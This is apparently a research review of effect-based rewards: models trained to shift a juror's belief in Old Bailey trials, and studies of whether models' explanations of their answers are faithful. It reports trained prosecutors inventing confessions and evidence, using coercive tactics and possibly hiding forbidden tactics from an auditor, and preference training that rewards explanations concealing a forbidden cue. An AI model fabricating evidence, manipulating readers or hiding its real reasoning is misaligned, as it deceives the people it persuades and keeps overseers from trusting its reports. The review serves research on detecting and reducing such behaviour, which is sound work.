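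## Persuaders rewarded for shifting a reader's belief

Google DeepMind's debate critic bluffed most when the judge couldn't check its claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for how far they shifted the belief of a reader who can check almost nothing. These persuaders argue a case instead of criticising a draft, but a debate critic rewarded for changing a judge's vote has much the same incentive. The study also counted false claims before and after training, which few studies of critics have done.

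Other researchers already use this reward to make models more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one reader model and found that its gains carried over to other reader models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards each turn of a conversation by how much it changes the reader model's internal belief. These changes add up to the final belief minus the initial one, so this is essentially the same reward spread over the conversation.

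### Old trials with a fixed list of evidence

In an ordinary argument it is hard to tell an invented fact from an obscure true one, so Wei and colleagues used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. Any witness, document or date the prosecutor mentions is a fabrication if it appears in neither the list nor the case summary.

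Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, took turns as the prosecutor. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was the juror. The prosecutor saw the whole list, while the juror saw only the summary and whatever the prosecutor presented. After each of three rounds, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was

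r = μ3 − μ0 + 0.1f,

where μ0 is the juror's starting probability, μ3 is the probability after the third round and f is a score for using the required format. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,121 of the trials, and the other 100 served as the test. As with a draft's score, μ0 cancels out of the advantages, so in practice the prosecutor is rewarded for the final belief. Whether the defendant was guilty makes no difference to the reward.

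The instructions matter too. The prosecutor was told, "Be honest about what you present." The juror was told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever it did reveal "is always true". The juror therefore had nothing to check a claim against and a reason not to doubt it. A judge reading a critique can usually check it against the draft. The results probably carry over best to criticisms that a judge can't check, such as a claim about what a missing source says, and less well to an alleged mistake on a line the judge can see.

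### More belief and more fabrication

| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

A shift of 0.86 takes the stubborn juror from 10% to 96%, and the largest possible shift is 0.90. So on average the juror ended up nearly certain of guilt, even though the strength of the evidence must have varied a good deal across the trials.

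The 4B prosecutor also lied more after training against the stubborn juror, fabricating something in almost all games, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one. This suggests that a sceptical judge won't necessarily keep a model honest. The stubborn juror was instructed to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof, but it had no way to check whether the proof was real.

For example, in one published game, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, explaining that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the next round, the 4B prosecutor produced a handwritten confession by one of the men and a surveillance video from the public house where they had met the sailor, although the trial took place before surveillance video existed.

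Both trained models also fabricated substantially more than they had before training in two settings that the training didn't cover, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one setting, a seller describes a house to a possible buyer, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels. The nutrition test had only 28 games, all built from the same five facts, so it is weaker evidence than the house test.

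### Honest and dishonest tactics that both pay

To find out why training had this effect, Wei and colleagues looked at which tactics were associated with a larger shift in belief. They listed 42 tactics and considered 11 of them misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, and the other seven put pressure on the reader. They then collected 8,800 games from the two models under various instructions, and an auditor model marked which tactics each game contained.

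Some trials are easier to win than others, and some instructions produce better arguments. The researchers therefore subtracted two averages from the juror's final belief y, one for the trial (β) and one for the combination of model and instructions (α). They did the same for x, which is 1 if a game contains the tactic and 0 if it doesn't. The association for each tactic is then

Corr(x − α_x − β_x, y − α_y − β_y).

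The tactics with the strongest positive associations included false information, misrepresentation of real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe, for example that guilt is now over 90% likely). Training had also increased these three the most. But some tactics on the honest list, including logical appeal, did well too. An honest tactic and a dishonest one earn the same reward if they move the juror equally far, so training can reinforce whichever the model finds first.

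These correlations don't show that each tactic caused the shift. An argument that includes more material may contain more of every tactic. The researchers also defined aligned tactics generously enough to include time pressure and creating a sense of scarcity. With a stricter definition, they would have found more manipulation, though not necessarily a larger increase.

### Whether the prosecutor knew its claims were false

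Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model recognises that it has no support, and hallucination if the model mistakes it for part of the record. To separate the two, they took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked each of the three versions whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one form of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was put back in the middle of the trial as prosecutor, and a judge interrupted to ask the question and required a truthful answer.

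Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, so they had become more blatant. But when given the same claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is error and that training weakens the model's ability to notice it.

This test gives only limited support for the second conclusion because every claim in it was false. A model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would get the same result as one that could no longer tell true claims from false ones. In the courtroom version, a model might also answer "true" because it is still arguing its case.

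The models' written reasoning is also inconclusive. The 4B prosecutor wrote that its case still had a "missing link", then invented the confession note and described it as if it had always been in the file. In a forgery trial, the 8B prosecutor reasoned that it needed a handwriting expert, bank records and a witness, then cited them as items 12, 13 and 14 of the evidence, which did not exist. The juror already put guilt at 92%, so the prosecutor had very little reward left to gain. Neither model wrote that it was making anything up, but both worked out what evidence would help before citing it, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the list.

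### Teaching, instructing and penalising

The prosecutor's fabrications don't seem to be mainly mistakes. Wei and colleagues added a second training goal, which was to classify claims as true or false. The examples included paraphrased true evidence and real evidence with one detail changed, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style. The prosecutor became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it was still rewarded for fabricating and used about as many misaligned tactics per game as before.

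They also tried telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden, and training it first on 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned tactics. These games came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic the auditor found. The table shows the change in the number of misaligned tactics per game.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
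|---|---|---|
| Instructions, before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games, before | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, before | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Instructions and penalties, after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| The same with GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The benefits in the first three rows faded once the models trained on belief shift without penalties. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's games still behaved somewhat better than the rest. In one example, a prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning, promised to avoid them, and then presented an invented letter dated 1 November 1849. It claimed the letter was written a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

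The effect of penalties lasted because they changed the model's reward, but they also limited how persuasive it became. With penalties and no clean games, the belief shift grew by 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model. Without penalties, the figures in the earlier table work out to growth of 76% and 132%, although those models started from simpler instructions. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's clean games to the penalties raised the growth to 31.0% and 48.5%, so seeing good honest arguments helped, especially for the larger model.

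Most of the improvement came from reducing coercive tactics. Distortion was harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty was too small. If an invented confession raised the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.90, the prosecutor would gain 0.45 and lose 0.30 to the penalty, so lying would still increase its reward. The auditor also records only whether a game contains false information, so fabrications after the first add no penalty. Penalizing each false claim would fix this second problem, but Wei and colleagues didn't try it.

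A penalised prosecutor can also mislead without stating anything false. In the case of the stolen clothes, the model trained with penalties and clean games dropped the confession and the video but still brought the juror to 0.82 by the second round. It left out testimony that one defendant's wife had carried the bag to her own bed. The rules allow the prosecutor to choose its evidence, so an auditor looking for false claims would have no reason to object.

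### One model as juror, auditor and source of penalties

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the juror in this study and also audited the tactics, and its audits determined the penalties. The prosecutors came from the same family of models. This overlap matters more for some results than for others.

Fabrication increased even in the runs without penalties. The auditor had no influence on the reward in those runs, so training didn't reward the prosecutor for fooling it. With penalties, the prosecutor gets the same reward whether it gives up a forbidden tactic or hides it from the auditor, so some of the reduction in the table could be due to concealment.

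Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. Two of the four model versions in this sample had trained with penalties, which is some reassurance that the reduction is real. But those two had trained for 100 steps, while the reductions in the table are from step 200. The sample also contained no games by prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, so the students did not check the auditor on the models that fabricated most. The students saw the auditor's verdicts as they worked, which may have raised the agreement.

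Replacing the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, gave a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned tactics, so the prosecutors had evidently learned more than the weak points of one juror. A Qwen3-14B prosecutor followed the same pattern, but Wei and colleagues tested no larger prosecutor.

### What happens with human readers

A model juror may respond to different things than a person does. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion than people did. Invented experts and documents might therefore persuade a model juror more easily than a human one.

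The best test of this with people is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a set of experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change the reader's belief. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

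With two open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The direction agrees with the Old Bailey result, but the loss of accuracy is small, and selecting among 12 replies is a much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

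The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, and models that make more claims tend to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. They also estimated that a persuader combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average across the study.

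Multiplying these figures shows that inaccurate claims rose from about 0.9 to 6.8 per conversation, close to the rise in the Old Bailey games. But accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.8. Wei and colleagues count fabrications but don't say how many claims the prosecutor made in total, so some of their increase could also come from the prosecutor making more claims.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained each model to imitate the messages that its audience preferred. The audiences were mostly simulated. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%.

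The levels were mostly low, however. In one comparison, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The same training barely improved Qwen's sales, so the extra falsehoods, which may have been due to chance, helped little, if at all. Llama's pitches did improve, and people preferred the trained version to the original 56.2% of the time.

False claims do seem to help when a persuader is arguing for something untrue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The researchers then repeated the experiment but told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of claims supporting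 the theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before.

This differs from the political experiments, probably because the amount of true material differed. A model arguing about government policy can find real facts for either side. Nearly all of the conspiracy theories were false, so a truthful advocate had few facts to use. The Old Bailey prosecutor had a similar problem after the first round, when it had used its best evidence and the juror still wanted more. A critic that must find fault with a correct solution has the same problem. The instruction to be truthful also worked better for Costello and colleagues than for Wei and colleagues, presumably because nobody went on to train GPT-4o to win.

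Readers can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 conversations in which models and skilled people tried to persuade others. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the reader's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. No one had trained these models on belief shift, and their accuracy varied widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders. But a developer who used such readers as graders would reward true and false claims about equally.

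Telling people what a persuader is trying to do reduces its influence more than labeling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no real difference. When people were also shown its instructions, including its goal and the order to conceal that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Seeing the instructions made people argue back more, but it didn't help them identify which of the chatbot's claims were false.

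## Explanations trained to please and explanations that predict the model

An auditor could check the Old Bailey prosecutor's claims about a trial against the list of evidence. When a model explains its own answer, it makes a claim about what led it to that answer. The explanation can be correct in every detail and still be unfaithful if the model got the answer some other way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps a reader achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. A reward for plausibility or utility is an effect reward, since it depends on what the explanation does to a reader.

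### Two ways to test an explanation

Nobody can yet trace an answer through billions of parameters, so researchers mostly test explanations against a model's behaviour. They can change part of the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that part.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With max set to 10 and min to 2, the program returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The names evidently caused the mistake, so an explanation that attributed it to careless arithmetic and left out the names would be unfaithful.

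Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, automated this kind of test. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and kept the cases where the model's answer changed. An explanation failed if it didn't contain the inserted word, and on average 54.81% failed. The researchers then showed each model the five input words that had received the most attention when it answered, and asked it to revise its explanation. The failure rate fell to 36.02%. But the test only checks whether the word appears, so a revision that includes more of the listed words can pass without being a more accurate explanation.

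The other approach is to test whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's next answer. Suppose a model decides that a 45-year-old doesn't have heart disease, but that an otherwise identical 65-year-old does. If it explained the first answer by citing normal cholesterol and blood pressure, a reader would expect the same answer for the older patient and be wrong. An explanation that cited the patient's age would have given the reader a better chance of predicting the second answer.

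Researchers call this property simulatability, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that early studies measured it with human readers, which is difficult to do on a large scale. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use models as readers and compare their accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalized simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

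If an explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A negative value means the explanation made predictions worse.

### A forbidden cue that the explanation leaves out

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether training on a reward model's preferences makes explanations less faithful. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two tasks in which the prompt contained a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

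In the Math Book task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "book" of solved problems that includes this one, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentions a person's occupation, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. In both tasks, the explanation is the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

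The researchers measured how much the model relied on the cue by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Even before training, the model solved 74.8% of the Math Book problems with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned using the solution.

A reward model sees only the prompt and the response, so it can't tell whether the model worked out a solution or copied it, and it can penalize copying only when the response admits it. When Ferreira and colleagues scored sample responses, correct answers that didn't mention the book of solutions did well. Admitting its use lowered the score only when the instructions forbade using the solutions, so the rule created a reward for hiding their use.

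The researchers first used the reward model without any training, sampling 16 responses and keeping the one it scored highest. These results are from the larger of their two reward models.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
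| BiasQA: stereotyped, with the occupation | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, without the occupation | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: admits using the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The BiasQA result is more worrying. The occupation raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.6 points before selection and 20.9 after it, while admissions rose by only 7 points. In Math Book, accuracy rose more without the solution than with it, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The jump to 93.6% therefore doesn't show that the model was copying more.

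Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt as ranked by a reward model. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue pointed to, didn't admit using the cue, and gave a different answer without it. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the model's single most likely response and for a majority vote of 16 responses. The rows with disclaimers show a remedy the researchers tried.

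| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, vote | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B reward model, disclaimers | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B reward model, disclaimers | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary preference training made unfaithful explanations more common in six of eight comparisons. The smallest of these increases, 0.9 points, amounts to two or three questions. With the 8B reward model, unfaithful explanations in BiasQA became rarer, so the harm depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly.

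### Telling the reward model what the cue did

The remedy gives the reward model the information it lacks. The researchers ran the model again without the cue. If the answer had matched the cue before and no longer did, they added a disclaimer to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK," before the reward model scored it. Adding the same sentence to every response had little effect on best-of-16 selection, so the benefit came from the causal information, not the wording.

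Disclaimers reduced unfaithful explanations in all eight comparisons in the table. In BiasQA, they brought the rate below the untrained model's, but in Math Book, the rate under majority voting stayed above the untrained model's 27.2%. A simpler version adds the disclaimer whenever the answer changes, so the developer doesn't need to know which answer the cue favours. It did worse in all four Math Book comparisons but better in three of the four BiasQA comparisons.

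However, the remedy doesn't reward honest explanations. A response that relied on the cue gets the disclaimer even if its explanation already discloses that reliance. Hiding the cue no longer benefits the model, but neither does disclosing it, so its best strategy is to stop using the cue. That may be what the developer wants, but in Math Book the trained models' responses still disclosed using the solutions only about 3% to 5% of the time, with or without disclaimers.

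The developer also has to know what the cue is and be able to remove it. Ferreira and colleagues designed both tasks to make this easy. Reading the cause from the model's internal activity would avoid the problem, but Karvonen and colleagues' results are discouraging. They gave a strong model a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of three tools for interpreting internal activity improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

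### Judges that accept an answer because it comes with reasons

A plausible explanation can also win approval for a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models that can read images judge answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and the researchers changed only the text that came with each answer.

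| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

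discrimination = z(W) − z(R), and strictness = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

Based on the table's averages, a plain justification changed discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61 and strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accepted more of both. Their overall accuracy fell less than 2 points from 58.3%, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

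Two control conditions show that an explanation had to support the answer in question to make the judges more lenient. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but had no content about the question made them slightly stricter. Reasoning copied from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter, and their rejection rate for right answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. Plausible explanations also changed confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time with the generic text.

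The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The eight open models were affected most. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

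Cai and colleagues didn't train a model against these judges, but their results suggest that such training would reinforce writing supporting explanations for both right and wrong answers. A supporting explanation raised the chance of acceptance by about 13 points for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one. Telling judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The benefits varied widely between judges, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse.

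### Explanations that do help predict a model

Mayne and colleagues offer the strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The health and business cases came from widely used datasets, such as patient records and census data, and differed within each pair in at most two features. Five other models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation.

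The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The benefit varied by subject, from 42.8% of the possible improvement on a set of diabetes cases to 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

Explanations misled all five predictors about 15% of the time with the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% with GPT-5.2 and 6.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The reasonable-sounding principle can't have decided the first answer if the model abandoned it in the second.

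A model that sometimes changes its answer at random can't be predicted perfectly, even if its explanation is honest. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The explanations achieved about 35% for each, so most of the shortfall isn't due to chance.

An explanation might also help only because it says something sensible about the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But explanations from another model, which had no access to how the first one reached its answer, gave roughly nine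 tenths of the benefit.

These results are compatible with those of Ferreira and colleagues, because the models in this study had little incentive to hide anything. They hadn't been told to ignore a patient's age, so they could mention its influence without revealing that they had broken an instruction. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether faithfulness in such cases carries over to cases where a model has an incentive to conceal its reasoning. They did find that when models predicted people's incomes, changes in sex or race weren't linked to more misleading explanations. They also tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that explanations may become more faithful during the later stages of training, which include training on preferences. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful in cases where a model has an incentive to conceal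 its reasoning, without making them less faithful in general.

### When rewarding prediction rewards truth

A reward for correct predictions is also an effect reward, because a correct prediction is an effect on the reader. But the prediction has to match what the model actually does, whereas the reward for shifting a juror's belief was the same whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. If the explanation misstates what drives the model, the reader will tend to predict wrongly and the reward will fall. The developer also doesn't need an expert to provide the right answer, because they can get it by running the model on the changed input.

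The reward covers only the changes that the developer tests. If every test alters a patient's cholesterol, an explanation loses no reward for leaving out age. The reward also works only if the reader uses the explanation, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that model readers can bypass it.

A model can also earn the reward by changing its behaviour instead of its explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, users can predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. Training could produce an accurate explanation by improving the explanation of a complicated policy, or by making the model adopt a crude policy that is easy to describe.

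Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on this kind of reward. In one setting, they added a cue to a two-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the explanation and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. On logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

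In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and agreed with her, without giving her opinion as the reason. After training, it still deferred to her, but wrote that it would normally answer yes and would adjust its response to match her view. This reward teaches a model to admit a bad influence, whereas the disclaimers used by Ferreira and colleagues discourage it from giving in to one.

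In the other setting, the reader predicted the model's answers to a variety of related questions, and training improved the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a reader that never saw the explanations improved as well, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better explanations.

Much of the gap between the two settings probably comes from how much of the answer the explanation can reveal. With a planted cue, the test is always the same question without the cue and has only two possible answers, so an explanation that says the cue was decisive reveals the outcome. That admission is true and useful, but it is a single fact. With related questions, the model writes its explanation without access to what the reader will have to predict, so it can't state the answer in advance and has to convey how it reasons. Prediction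 is a better test of the whole explanation in this second setting, where training achieved much less.

The models' learning was also fairly narrow, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. They scored the reader by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it caught and the share of other answers it correctly cleared. Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

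The score also depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning alone scored about 67% on new kinds of cue, while a method that also had the model rewrite its unfaithful explanations as training examples scored 81%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the explanations from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed their length.

Karvonen and colleagues got broader transfer with a simpler task. They showed models an edit to a prompt and trained them to answer yes or no to whether it would change their behaviour. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had already tested each edit. The models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which weren't part of the training. Training them to write full explanations gave weaker, mixed results. A yes-or-no answer is easier to check than an explanation but gives less information,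 and a model can get it right for the wrong reasons, as the mathematics critics did with their verdicts.

### Training on one test and scoring on another

Developers can also train a model directly on explanations that pass a faithfulness test. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built such explanations by finding the word that mattered most to each answer. If p(ŷ | x) is the probability that the model gives its answer ŷ to a text x, the influence of a word w is

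I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w).

Suppose a model is 95% confident that "I hate waking up early" is negative, and only 40% confident when "hate" is blacked out. The influence of "hate" is then 0.55. The researchers used the most influential word to write explanations in three styles. The model could name the word, black it out, or replace it with one that should reverse the answer, such as "love". An explanation passed the test if making the edit changed the model's answer.

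Training two older models on these examples raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 comparisons. For the 13-billion-parameter model on the sentiment task, the pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blacking it out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. These rates look low partly because many answers don't depend on a single word. In a sample from the sentiment task, even the explanations the researchers built for training passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

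Training on one style of explanation also improved explanations in the others. This is encouraging, but all three tests measure whether editing important words changes the answer, and the researchers used the same kind of edit to build the training examples. Transfer to a different kind of test would be better evidence that the explanations had become more faithful.

A study that forms a chapter of Sun's thesis looked for such transfer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models separately on each of these tests of written reasoning:

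- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, and the model should become less confident in its answer.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, with the same expected result.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error and lets the model continue from there, again with the same expected result.
- Paraphrasing rewords part of the reasoning, and the answer should stay the same.
- An unlearning test makes the model forget the knowledge behind one step, and the answer should change.

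For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of reasoning, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. They then measured the model's scores on the other tests.

Training on one of the first four tests raised the score on another of the four in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two thirds. About half would rise by chance if training had no effect on the other tests. Training on Adding Mistake, though, lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the unlearning test raised scores on the other kinds of test more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. Most of these changes were small, averaging about 0.02 with DPO on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

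The conflict between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing suggests how a model can do well on a faithfulness test without becoming more faithful. Early Answering, Filler Token and Adding Mistake all reward a model for losing confidence when its reasoning changes. A model could score well on all three by becoming sensitive to any change in the text, including harmless rewording.

Sun and colleagues saw a hint of this when they merged pairs of trained models. Merging the Llama model trained on Early Answering with the one trained on Filler Token raised the scores on those tests from 0.121 to 0.376 and from 0.155 to 0.380, far more than training on either test alone. But the Paraphrasing score, which should be zero, went from −0.022 to −0.040, and it moved away from zero in all six merged models. The shift is small, and training on these tests didn't generally make the models' answers less accurate.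 Still, a developer who looked only at the two tests used in training would have seen a large gain in faithfulness and missed the loss on Paraphrasing.
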